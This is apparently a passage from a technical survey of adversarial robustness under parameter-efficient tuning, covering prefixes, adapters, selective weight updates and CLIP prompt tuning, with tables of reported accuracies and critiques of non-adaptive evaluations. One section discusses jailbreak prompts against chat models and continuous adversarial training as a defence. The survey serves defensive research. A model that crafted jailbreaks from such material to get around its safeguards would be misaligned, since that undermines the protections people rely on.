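HyperAT scored 50.29% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 49.21% for the best of the four methods with full fine-tuning. It also did better on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but scored slightly lower on the larger ViT-L (50.87% compared with 51.13%). It trains 18.3 million parameters on ViT-B, about a fifth as many as full fine-tuning and four times as many as FullLoRA.

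The gain probably comes from combining training methods rather than from training few parameters. HyperAT scored 48.21% with two methods, slightly below standard adversarial training with full fine-tuning, and 50.59% with five. Lv and colleagues didn't combine the methods under full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning might have benefited just as much.

Two methods use LoRA as an add-on defence. *Elytra* (2025) trains rank-16 LoRA modules on adversarial images and adds them to an already tuned model as "security patches". This would let a developer respond to a new attack without retraining the whole model, but a patch trained on one set of attacked images needs testing against new attacks computed on the patched model. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) places LoRA only in the projection head, the last layer of an encoder that handles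 several kinds of input. The rest of the encoder stays frozen, so this method can't separate inputs that the earlier layers have already mapped to the same features.

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) trains even fewer parameters. It adds ten trained vectors to the input of a frozen DINOv2, which amounts to 7,680 numbers for the base-size model. Training takes about 200 steps on 1,600 images. It adjusts the vectors to keep each image's features close to the original ones, both when the image is unaltered and when an attack on the original model has altered it.

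On ImageNet, the tokens raised the base model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.9% to 46.4%, and the large model's from 1.8% to 60.1%. The base model's clean accuracy barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.1%. These results are less remarkable than they look because the attacks were computed on the original model, without the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box attacks because the attacker knows all the original weights, but in practice they are transfer attacks, the same kind the tokens were trained to resist.

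The defence therefore depends on keeping the tokens secret. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could quickly train a similar set and use it to design a better attack, but they didn't test this or an adaptive attack that uses the real tokens. Hua and colleagues' deep visual prompts better show what a few added vectors can achieve against an attacker who knows them. After adversarial training from an ordinary ViT, these prompts reached 31.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and much less on Caltech-256.

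## Defending language models by training adapters, prefixes or selected weights

Because words are discrete, adversarial training on text either alters word vectors or adds sentences already altered by an attack such as PWWS to the training data.

Altering word vectors takes less computation than swapping words because it uses gradients instead of a slow search through candidate words. It can also cover many swaps at once. Suppose replacing "good" with "decent" moves a word's vector by a distance of 2. Training against every alteration up to a distance of 3 then covers this swap, as well as many vectors that match no word. Paraphrases are harder to cover this way because they change the order and number of words.

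Attacked sentences are closer to what a real attacker would submit, but a model trained on them may learn to resist only the attack that produced them. Yang and Liu added sentences altered by PWWS while training a prefix on SST-2. Between epochs 20 and 100, accuracy under PWWS rose from 48.1% to 56.6%, but accuracy under VIPER, which replaces characters with lookalikes, fell from 42.1% to 23.0%.

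### Adversarial training of prefixes

Yang and Liu also compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights, and ten trained prefix positions. Their adversarial training altered the word vectors with ten gradient steps. Besides PWWS, VIPER and TextBugger, they tested SCPN, which paraphrases each sentence, and universal triggers, which put the same three tokens in front of every input. The table gives accuracy on SST-2. The "test-time step" in the last two rows is their own defence, explained below.

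| Version | Unaltered (%) | PWWS (%) | VIPER (%) | SCPN (%) | TextBugger (%) | Triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 30.15 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Prefix, ordinary | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, adversarial | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 48.27 | 44.59 | 14.17 |
| Prefix, adversarial, 20 epochs | 89.51 | 32.02 | 17.35 | 43.33 | 27.38 | 8.57 |
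| Prefix, adversarial, 100 epochs | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| Prefix, ordinary, with test-time step | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 58.54 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
| Prefix, adversarial (100 epochs), with test-time step | 93.79 | 57.55 | 43.60 | 60.68 | 57.17 | 91.05 |

Without the test-time step, full fine-tuning was more robust than the prefix under four of the five attacks after ordinary training, and under all five after adversarial training. Averaged over the attacks, adversarial training raised accuracy by 17.5 points for full fine-tuning but only 8.9 for the prefix trained for 100 epochs. Stopping the prefix at 20 epochs raised its average by about four points but lowered its clean accuracy by four, and it still trailed full fine-tuning under every attack. The comparison covers a single dataset, but the gap is much wider than LoRA's usual deficit of two or three points on CIFAR-10.

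Prefixes may be hard to train to resist attacks. Yang and Liu tried a common variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean text and its altered version. With the weaker penalty, clean accuracy stayed at zero for 15 epochs, reached about 27% at epoch 17 and was back at zero by epoch 19. With the stronger penalty, it stayed at zero for all 20 epochs.

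Adversarial training also removed much of prefix tuning's speed advantage. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, training time rose from about 6 hours to 30 for SST-2, and from 23 hours to 267 for SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The storage advantage remains, since a prefix takes up 2 megabytes and a fully tuned copy of the model takes up 725.

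### Adjusting the prefix at test time

Yang and Liu's defence, robust prefix-tuning, avoids this drawback by adjusting the model when the test inputs arrive. For each training example that the tuned model classifies correctly, it first records the hidden state (the vector inside a layer) at the position where the model predicts the label. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these states vary most, and a matrix Q projects any state onto them.

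For a new input with hidden state h, the part that lies outside these directions is

h(I − Q).

Before making a prediction, the method trains an extra prefix and adds it to the original one. The training takes five or ten gradient steps and doesn't need the correct label. It minimizes the part of the hidden states in the bottom three layers that lies outside the space in which correctly classified examples vary. Suppose that hidden states have three coordinates and that correctly classified examples vary only in the first two. An attacked sentence with the state (3, 1, 2) is then a distance of 2 from the plane of correctly classified examples, and the extra prefix pushes its third coordinate towards zero.

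On SST-2, an ordinary prefix with this step was more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning under all five attacks. This comparison doesn't show that freezing the weights caused the difference, because Yang and Liu never applied the step to the fully tuned model, though an extra prefix could also be added there. The gains were smaller on other data. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 43.0% to 53.9% on AG News and from 25.5% to 34.7% on SNLI, while accuracy under VIPER on AG News rose only from 24.6% to 24.9%.

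The step increases the time to test 1,821 SST-2 sentences from 0.3 to 1.0 minutes. Recording the hidden states took one minute on SST-2 but 12 hours on SNLI, though Yang and Liu suggest using only a sample of the training examples.

None of the five attacks takes the test-time step into account. VIPER and SCPN don't use the target model. PWWS and TextBugger do, but the method adjusts the extra prefix on batches of sentences they have already altered, which suggests that their search ran against the model without that prefix. An adaptive attack looks feasible. The method computes Q from correctly classified examples of both classes, so a hidden state can lie almost entirely within the usual directions and still fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. An attacker could look for word swaps that flip the prediction while keeping h(I − Q) small. Each candidate would require five or ten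 extra gradient steps, which would make the attack slower.

The defence seems to work against triggers chosen without knowledge of it, raising accuracy from 5% to 86%. Subtracting the batch's average state could have inflated this result, because every input in a test batch carried the same three trigger tokens. To check this, Yang and Liu tested one sentence at a time. Accuracy was still 73%, and it rose to 88% when they subtracted the average state of the training examples instead.

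### Mixing a clean and an adversarial adapter

Nguyen and Le, in *Adapters Mixup*, also adjust the model for each input, but they do so by combining adapters trained in advance. One adapter learns from clean text and the other from attacked text. With θ₀ for the frozen backbone and Δ for the weights of each adapter, the model that classifies a given text is

θ = θ₀ + β Δ_clean + (1 − β) Δ_adv.

The mixing weight β depends on how unsure the adapters are, measured by the entropy of their predictions. Entropy is zero for a fully confident prediction and highest when all classes look equally likely. If H is the entropy of the clean adapter's prediction, and H_max and H_min are the highest and lowest values among 100 clean training examples, the clean adapter's score is

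(H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min).

If entropy ranges from 0 to 0.6 and a text's entropy is 0.15, the score is 0.75. The adversarial adapter supplies a second score, calibrated on 100 attacked examples, and β is the average of the two. If the second score were 0.65, β would be 0.70, and the model processing the text would mix 70% clean adapter with 30% adversarial adapter.

The table gives averages over five classification tasks and four word-substitution attacks, with training and testing on the same attack.

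| Method | RoBERTa, clean (%) | RoBERTa, attacked (%) | BERT, clean (%) | BERT, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.7 | 49.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Attacked text only | 55.7 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | 89.8 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 61.1 |
| Equal average of two whole models | 77.1 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
| Equal average of two adapters | 90.6 | 66.7 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
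| Adapters mixed for each input | 91.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Mixing adapters for each input beats plain adversarial training by more than five points on attacked text and keeps almost all the clean accuracy. The advantage is smaller when the attack wasn't used in training. On MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, RoBERTa with mixed adapters trained on TextFooler examples scored 89.9% on clean text and 68.6% under TextFooler, compared with 87.8% and 64.1% for plain adversarial training. When both methods were trained only on examples from PWWS, a different attack, mixed adapters scored 89.3% on clean text and 58.0% under TextFooler, compared with 87.0% and 56.4% for plain adversarial training.

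Plain adversarial training here appears to update the whole model, so the comparison includes a fully tuned baseline. It lacks a single adapter trained on both clean and adversarial text, so the results can't separate the effect of freezing the backbone from the effect of mixing adapters. Freezing clearly helps with averaging, though. Two adapters that share a backbone average well, while the weights of two separately tuned whole models diverge, and averaging them loses more than 14 points of clean accuracy on RoBERTa compared with training on clean text alone.

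Choosing β for each input matters most when there are several adversarial adapters. With this method, as Nguyen and Le raised the number of known attacks from one to three, the mixed RoBERTa model's accuracy under a new attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. When they instead averaged the adapters equally for every input, accuracy under attack fell from 64.7% to 59.8% and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 76.4%.

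However, the attacked scores are a seriously flawed measure of robustness. On SST-2, a BERT model trained only on text altered by PWWS classified 82.6% of attacked sentences correctly but just 19.3% of unaltered ones, where guessing would get 50%. This is probably because PWWS picks words that make a positive sentence look negative, so the model learned to label negative-looking sentences as positive. An attacker could defeat this model by submitting ordinary sentences. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the 82.6% measures how well the model recognises the traces of one attack.

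An adapter trained on such text probably learns much the same rule, and β then determines when the mixed model applies it. Entropy works as a signal partly because attacks like TextFooler stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the clean adapter's prediction uncertain. If an attacker kept swapping words until the clean adapter predicted the wrong label with high confidence, the low entropy would favour that adapter. The reported tests use attacked datasets, but an attack on the complete mixed model would be a much better test of its robustness.

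### Updating selected weights

*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead trains on ordinary text but holds back updates that seem likely to make the model fragile. It passes each text through the model twice. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, makes the two predictions differ slightly. The method computes how strongly each weight affects this difference and freezes the weights that affect it most for that training step. With a threshold of 60%, it updates the 60% of weights with the smallest effect. Another version freezes weights whose current gradient differs sharply from its recent average, and an ensemble combines both criteria.

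ROSE updates only selected weights at each step, but it is not parameter-efficient. The selection changes at every step, so almost any weight may have changed by the end, and the finished model takes as much storage as a fully tuned one. By contrast, the sparse training that worked on images selected its weights once, using those with the largest gradients on attacked inputs.

Jiang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on four AdvGLUE tasks, and the table averages the results over the tasks and five random seeds. Two of their baselines, SMART and FreeLB, are forms of adversarial training that update every weight. Child-Tuning updates only the weights it estimates to be most informative for the task.

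| Method | Base, clean (%) | Base, AdvGLUE (%) | Large, clean (%) | Large, AdvGLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 | 24.8 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Child-Tuning | 88.4 | 22.6 | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| SMART | 89.2 | 35.3 | 92.2 | 60.0 |
| FreeLB | 89.6 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 59.2 |
| ROSE, ensemble | 88.9 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 64.3 |

ROSE has the highest AdvGLUE score at both model sizes and loses very little clean accuracy. Child-Tuning does slightly worse than full fine-tuning, so updating fewer weights does not by itself improve robustness. As with image models, robustness depends more on which weights are updated than on how many.

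The large gain on RoBERTa-base is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the base models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on these four tasks. The training recipe also has a large effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base averaged 39.5% on the same tasks, within two points of ROSE. The RoBERTa-large result is better evidence because the scores are above chance, though more than half of that gain comes from QQP.

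Jiang and colleagues avoided automatic attacks because these often produce invalid or ambiguous examples, so they did not test the ROSE models against attacks tailored to those models.

### Keeping the pretrained features

Staying close to the pretrained model may be what helps, however many weights change. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this idea with adversarial full fine-tuning. They argue that adversarial training makes a model forget more of its pretraining than ordinary tuning does, because it takes more steps and has to fit unusual inputs. On IMDB, the distance between the tuned and pretrained weights grew throughout adversarial training.

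Their training attack replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its allowed substitutes, such as 70% "film", 20% "movie" and 10% "picture". This suits text better than moving the word vectors freely, because the altered vectors stay among those of real synonyms.

They compare two ways of limiting forgetting. A weight penalty adds λ‖W − W₀‖ to the loss, where W₀ is the pretrained weights. Their own method, RIFT, works on features instead. It takes a batch of texts with the same label and trains the model so that the features of an attacked text match the pretrained features of the original text better than those of the other texts in the batch. With s for the tuned features of the attacked text, tᵢ for the pretrained features of its original and f for a learned similarity score, the added loss is

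−log [ exp f(s, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(s, tⱼ) ].

The tuned features don't have to equal the pretrained ones. They only have to retain enough information to identify the text.

The next table gives accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly recombines altered sentences and keeps those that fool the model best.

| Training of all weights | IMDB, BERT (%) | IMDB, RoBERTa (%) | SNLI, BERT (%) | SNLI, RoBERTa (%) |
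|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial | 74.8 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, weight penalty | 73.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Adversarial, RIFT | 77.2 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

The weight penalty lowered accuracy in all four settings under this attack and had mixed effects under PWWS. RIFT raised accuracy in every setting under both attacks, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Dong and colleagues also tried Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training, but it raised accuracy by less than a point. Adversarial training itself raised accuracy far more than any of these refinements, by 18 to 60 points depending on the model, dataset and attack.

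That robustness seems to come with much lower accuracy on clean text. BERT scored about 78% on unaltered IMDB reviews after adversarial training, with or without RIFT, while the BERT model trained on clean text in *Adapters Mixup* scored 88.9%. The two groups used different recipes, so the true loss may be smaller than eleven points.

LoRA and adapters protect the pretrained weights but not the features, which were the part worth preserving. Shafahi and colleagues' penalty on image features supports this view, although a similar penalty didn't help in the adversarial training of the ResNet-50 in *TWINS*. RIFT may have fared better because its requirement is looser. Dong and colleagues updated every weight in all their experiments, so we don't know whether RIFT would help LoRA. They also succeeded with the kind of consistency penalty that failed for Yang and Liu's prefixes. This is another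 hint that full fine-tuning is easier to train against attacks, though the models and training attacks differed.

### Summaries and small LoRA updates

Most current uses of LoRA involve generated text, where robustness is harder to define because there is no single correct label. In their 2026 work on prompt perturbations, Li and colleagues focus on summaries. A summary of an altered article can resemble the original summary almost word for word and still get one crucial number wrong. They therefore split the output into segments at punctuation marks, and represent each segment by the average of its hidden states. They then match the segments produced from the clean and altered articles, and compute how far each one has drifted, d_u. For U segments, the added loss is

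(1/U) Σ d_u + (1/b) log Σ exp(b d_u),

where a large b makes the second term depend mostly on the worst segment. With drifts of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the mean is only 0.3, but the second term is at least 0.7. Another penalty limits the size of the LoRA matrices for queries and keys, in line with the argument that large updates amplify disturbances.

The results don't support that argument very well. With Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, a measure of the size of the LoRA updates was 58 for the method and 462 for SMART, which was also trained through LoRA. The much smaller updates didn't improve the combined robustness score, which mostly reflects whether the summary keeps its meaning and was 0.4419 for both. With the method, overlap with reference summaries fell less (7% compared with 12%), but the meaning shifted slightly more.

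On news articles with BART-base, a smaller model, Li and colleagues report an 81% smaller loss of overlap than with SMART. This figure uses an average loss of 0.0012, but the three results being averaged have a mean of 0.0026, which makes the reduction about 60%. The loss with SMART was already below 1%, and SMART preserved meaning slightly better on the same articles.

All the baselines used LoRA, so the experiments can't show whether full fine-tuning would be more or less robust. An attacker who searched for the most damaging wording would also probably cause much larger changes than the tested alterations did.

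### Chat models

For chat models, the usual threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content it should refuse. Searching for such prompts word by word is too slow to repeat at every training step, so recent methods alter the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens instead. It is again unclear why resistance to altered vectors should carry over to real text.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial answer for a much simpler model, a linear-attention transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its input. The attacker appends misleading examples, much as a jailbreak may append a suffix to a request. The paper derives an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls as training allows larger changes to the vectors. At least in this setting, training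 on larger vector changes can therefore protect against changes to the actual input.

The bound also depends on the matrix that turns inputs into vectors. It is small when the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions, are neither too large nor too small. This could matter for the choice of tuning method, because LoRA usually leaves a language model's embedding matrix frozen and so keeps the singular values from pretraining, while full fine-tuning can change them. Whether this difference has any practical effect is unknown. Testing it would require training the same chat model both ways against the same altered vectors, then trying new jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens, since users can't submit vectors. The test would also need harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly robust.

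## Learning robust prompts for CLIP

Developers can defend CLIP by changing its text prompts, an option that ordinary image classifiers don't offer. Adversarial prompt tuning uses gradient descent to search for class descriptions that still match the right images after an attack. The reported gains are large, but some depend on the attacker not knowing the learned prompt, and others on an image encoder that had already undergone adversarial training.

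### The training loop

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, call their version of the algorithm APT. The description of class j consists of M trainable vectors followed by the name of the class:

t_j = [v₁, …, v_M, name of class j].

Each training step first attacks a batch of images with three steps of PGD, which alter the pixels to raise the loss. The loss is high when an image's features match a wrong description better than the right one. The algorithm then computes the loss on the altered images, backpropagates it through the frozen text encoder to the vectors v, and updates only those vectors.

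Each vector has 512 numbers, so 16 vectors shared by all classes contain 8,192 trainable parameters. A class-specific version gives each class its own 16 vectors, or 819,200 parameters for 100 classes.

The attack pushes an image away from a set of text descriptions, and the choice of descriptions strongly affects robustness. APT uses the descriptions it has learned so far, so it has to compute a new attack at every training step. Using the fixed description "a photo of a ..." takes less computation, because each image is attacked once and the result is reused. Li and colleagues compared the two on 11 datasets, ranging from ImageNet to textures and satellite pictures, with 16 training examples per class and perturbations of up to 4/255. Average robust accuracy was 20.2% with new attacks and 12.3% with fixed ones. Hand-written descriptions, which need no training, gave 10.3%.

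### Fitting prompts to stored attacks

AdvPT, an earlier method, relies entirely on fixed attacks. In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) attack each training image once, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and store the features of the altered image. Without running the image encoder again, they then fit 32 text vectors so that each image's stored features lie closest to the description of its true class. They estimate that this makes training more than 100 times faster than ordinary adversarial training.

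AdvPT made an ordinary CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder more robust to 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet, from 6.4% to 37.4% on flowers and from 22.2% to 55.4% on satellite images. Clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 66.1% to 69.1%.

These results are at twice the usual budget, but they are less remarkable than they seem because the attacker knew nothing of the prompt tuning. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has only the weights of both encoders. Their PGD attack uses no text. It pushes an image's features away from their original position, and features can move a long way without coming closer to a wrong description.

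The undefended model's accuracy of 6.6% is a sign that Zhang and colleagues' attack is weak. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead aimed PGD at the class descriptions of a similar CLIP model. They reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 1.6% with a budget of 1/255, one-sixteenth of what Zhang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues also found that randomly resizing each image, without any training, restored accuracy under their attack to 53.3%.

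AdvPT has another advantage in this test because the stored training features and the test features both come from PGD attacks that push features away from their starting point. The prompt can therefore learn the typical traces of that attack, much as some text adapters learned the traces of PWWS.

Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with a loss that does compare images with text. The undefended models scored 0.0% on every dataset, and AdvPT scored between 3.3% and 29.5%, depending on the dataset and model size. Under their threat model, though, the attacker presumably targeted the hand-written descriptions, not the learned ones.

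### What knowing the prompt is worth

To measure how much using the wrong prompt weakens an attack, Li and colleagues attacked trained APT models using either the learned prompt or one of six others, including "a photo of a ..." and strings of random letters and digits. With the learned prompt, robust accuracy was 24.8% for shared vectors and 27.1% for class-specific ones. With the other six, it was at least 35.3% and 42.0%, respectively. A model can therefore look 10 to 15 points more robust when the attacker doesn't know its prompt, a difference about as large as AdvPT's whole gain on ImageNet.

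Keeping the prompt secret could give a developer some protection. But an attacker could probably train a similar prompt on similar images and attack that.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retested AdvPT against an attacker who knows the prompt. The test used the same adversarially trained encoder as APT and perturbations of up to 4/255. Trained on all the training data, AdvPT had a robust accuracy of 9.1% on ImageNet, slightly below the 10.3% for hand-written descriptions. Its average over 11 datasets was 15.3%, compared with 10.4% for hand-written descriptions and 23.7% for APT.

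AdvPT's remaining advantage seems to come mostly from learning the task. With 16 examples per class, Li and colleagues found APT 6.9 points more robust on average than prompts trained on unaltered images, which implies a score of about 13.3% for those ordinary prompts. AdvPT scored 13.1% in Zhao and colleagues' test with 16 examples. The comparison is probably fair, because the two groups' scores for APT and for hand-written descriptions agree to within 0.1 points in this setting. When the attacker knows the prompt, fitting it to stored attacks seems to make it no more robust than ordinary prompt tuning does.

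### The encoder's contribution to APT

APT does resist an attacker who knows the prompt, but its image encoder had already undergone adversarial training on all of ImageNet with TeCoA, a method that usually updates the whole encoder. Li and colleagues used a separate TeCoA encoder for each attack budget. The table gives average robust accuracy over the 11 datasets under 100 steps of PGD, for different numbers of training examples per class. "All" means the full training set, except on ImageNet, where it means 100 examples per class.

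| Method on the robust encoder | 1/255, one example (%) | 1/255, 16 examples (%) | 1/255, all (%) | 4/255, one example (%) | 4/255, 16 examples (%) | 4/255, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written descriptions | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| APT, shared vectors | 35.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| APT, class-specific vectors | 26.2 | 49.1 | 57.1 | 8.1 | 20.7 | 27.0 |
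| Adversarial linear probing | 21.7 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 8.5 | 22.9 | 27.5 |

When APT is trained on all the data, the encoder and hand-written descriptions alone provide nearly 60% of its final robust accuracy at 1/255 and about 40% at 4/255. APT depends on the encoder even more than these shares suggest, because the learned prompt helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Li and colleagues tried APT on an ordinary CLIP encoder, it either failed to improve on hand-written descriptions or collapsed during training.

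This is expected from the argument about feature collisions, because changing the text cannot separate images whose features coincide or reduce how far an attack moves image features. A learned prompt can only move the text features of the classes so that attacked images are less likely to be misclassified.

A text prompt is in fact a restricted form of linear probing. CLIP's score for class j is the cosine similarity between the image's features z and the features of the description, which are written T_j here:

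cos(z, T_j) = (z · T_j) / (‖z‖ ‖T_j‖).

The length of z is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the prediction. The predicted class is the one with the highest z · u_j, where u_j is T_j scaled to length one. This is a linear classifier whose weight matrix has the vectors u_j as rows. A linear layer can exactly reproduce the classifier that any text prompt produces, so the most robust linear layer is at least as robust as the most robust prompt.

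With at least 16 examples per class, adversarial linear probing is at least as robust as APT with shared vectors at both budgets. It either beats APT with class-specific vectors or comes within 0.5 points of it. APT does better when data are scarce, because class names and the text encoder give it a sensible starting point, while a new linear layer has to learn every class from scratch. With one example per class, linear probing does worse than the hand-written descriptions.

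The text encoder also helps when the images change style. Li and colleagues trained on 16 examples per ImageNet class at 4/255. Linear probing was slightly more robust than APT on ImageNet itself (12.9% versus 12.3%), but on sketches of the same classes, APT scored 8.0%, hand-written descriptions 7.2% and linear probing 5.1%.

The title's claim that one word is enough holds in a limited sense. With a single trained vector and 16 examples per class, average robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 10.3% to 16.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 33.0% to 43.6%. Clean accuracy started low because adversarial training of the encoder had reduced it. Ordinary CLIP with hand-written descriptions classifies about 62% of unaltered images correctly on the same datasets. APT with shared vectors reached only 54.9%, even with all the training data.

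The gains remain under AutoAttack but are smaller. With all the training data and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the scores were 8.6% for hand-written descriptions, 19.7% for shared vectors and 22.5% for class-specific ones.

### Prompts inside the image encoder

Making an ordinary CLIP model robust requires changing how its image encoder computes features. FAP, by Zhou and colleagues, does this without changing the encoder's weights. It inserts two trained vectors into each of the first nine blocks of both the image encoder and the text encoder. A trained linear map computes the text vectors from the image vectors. FAP has about 0.4 million trainable parameters in total.

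FAP also uses a different loss. Let p(x) be the class probabilities for an unaltered image and p(x′) those for its attacked version, and let z and z′ be the two sets of image features. The loss is

CE(p(x), y) + λ [1 + cos(z, z′)] KL(p(x), p(x′)).

CE is the usual classification loss, computed here on the unaltered image. KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so this term penalises predictions that change under attack.

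The factor in square brackets is more surprising, because one would expect a robust encoder to keep the clean and attacked features close together. The factor is 2 if the features point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so moving them apart can halve the penalty for the same disagreement. Zhou and colleagues argue that separating the features prevents the model from lowering its loss by making the training attacks very weak.

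Zhou and colleagues trained FAP from an ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP model with 16 examples per class. They split each dataset's classes into two groups, trained on one and tested on both. The perturbation budget was 1/255 for both training and testing. The table gives averages over 11 datasets under 100 steps of PGD.

| Prompts | Seen classes, clean (%) | Seen classes, robust (%) | New classes, clean (%) | New classes, robust (%) |
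|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the image input only | 31.7 | 14.4 | 30.4 | 13.4 |
| Deep, image and text separate | 59.0 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| Deep, image computed from text | 60.4 | 30.7 | 46.2 | 20.3 |
| FAP | 70.5 | 38.1 | 49.6 | 21.9 |

Without a defence, the same CLIP model averages about 4% accuracy under this attack, so the deep prompts add robustness that the encoder lacked. Text prompts alone did not, and Zhou and colleagues found that training them on more examples brought hardly any extra robustness, although clean accuracy reached 60.7% with 16 examples per class.

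Putting prompts on the image side isn't sufficient either, as the first row of the table shows. The depth of the prompts seems to matter more. In a test on one dataset, robust accuracy was 19.0% with prompts in two blocks, 41.5% with four and 58.0% with ten. Increasing the number of vectors per block from two to 12 raised it only from 56.9% to 61.8%. This agrees with the collision argument, because prompts in more blocks can alter more of the encoder's computation.

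The unusual factor in the loss contributes fairly little. Training the same prompts on attacked images alone gave 30.1% robust accuracy on seen classes. Adding the clean images and the KL term raised it to 37.7%, and adding the factor raised it to 39.2%. That last gain of 1.5 points is smaller than FAP's standard deviation of 2.2 points over three runs.

Training sometimes failed when the link was reversed so that text vectors determined image vectors. The KL term fell to zero early while the clean loss stayed high. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the text prompt converging to a trivial solution. For example, if all the class descriptions have the same features, every image gets equal scores for all classes, and no attack can change that. Computing the text vectors from the image vectors leaves the text side less freedom and avoided the problem.

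FAP needs much less training than earlier visual prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 images from each ImageNet class, about 1.25% of the dataset, and tested it on other datasets without further training. It averaged 25.1% robust accuracy after 0.7 days of training on one graphics card. Visual prompts trained on all of ImageNet reached 25.2% after 50 days.

But PGD seems to overestimate this robustness. Just two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced FAP's average, which includes ImageNet, to 17.4%. Older deep prompts, whose text prompts determine their image prompts, also scored 17.4%. So FAP has no advantage over them at 1/255, though it leads by 10.2% to 9.6% at 4/255.

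The small perturbation budget probably explains much of FAP's success. Hua and colleagues also trained deep visual prompts from CLIP, but with a larger budget of 8/255, and got only 4.9% robust accuracy on Caltech-256.

### Robustness on unseen classes

CLIP is attractive partly because a user can add a class by writing its name. This still works with a learned prompt, because the user can put the new name after the trained vectors, but the robustness carries over only partly. FAP's robust accuracy was 16 points lower on new classes than on seen ones. Clean accuracy was 21 points lower, so much of the loss comes from poorer recognition in general. The proportion of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack also fell, from roughly 54% to 44%.

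Compared with separate deep prompts, FAP gained 5.7 points of robust accuracy on the classes it was trained on but only 0.3 on new ones, where its results varied by 2.6 points between runs.

The variety of training classes seems to matter. Li and colleagues trained a single APT vector on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on ten other datasets at 4/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.3% with hand-written descriptions to 12.1%. Over 40% of that gain came from one dataset of cats and dogs, and the average gain on the other nine was 1.2 points.

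A prompt trained on fewer classes roughly halved both the robust and the clean accuracy that the encoder already had on other datasets with hand-written descriptions. Zhao and colleagues trained APT on Caltech101, which has about 100 classes, and tested it on nine other datasets at the same budget. It averaged 3.4% robust and 14.8% clean accuracy. They don't make the comparison themselves, but their results for hand-written descriptions on the same nine datasets average 6.7% and 27.4%.

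Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tracked this failure during training. They trained prompts on some of the classes in Caltech101 at 4/255. The loss on attacked test images stayed stable for those classes but kept rising for the others. The gap between the attacked and clean losses also widened for those other classes, so worse recognition alone doesn't explain the rise. They call this robust generalisation overfitting, and a developer who monitors only the training classes wouldn't notice it.

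They blame shortcuts, meaning features that are hard to attack in the training classes but have no stable connection to what the images show. Their toy example has two features, the first meaningful and the second a shortcut. In the training classes, positive examples are centred on (1.5, 3.0) and negative ones on (−1.5, −3.0). If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, a classifier that uses only the meaningful feature fails on the average example at ε = 1.5, while one that uses only the shortcut fails at ε = 3.0. Adversarial training therefore favours the shortcut. In the new classes the shortcut is reversed, with positive examples centred on (1.5, −3.0), so a classifier that relies on it gets nearly everything wrong.

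The example shows how adversarial training can favour a feature that doesn't transfer. But the shortcut classifier fails on new classes even without an attack, so the example doesn't reproduce the widening gap between attacked and clean losses. It also assumes a complete reversal, which is extreme.

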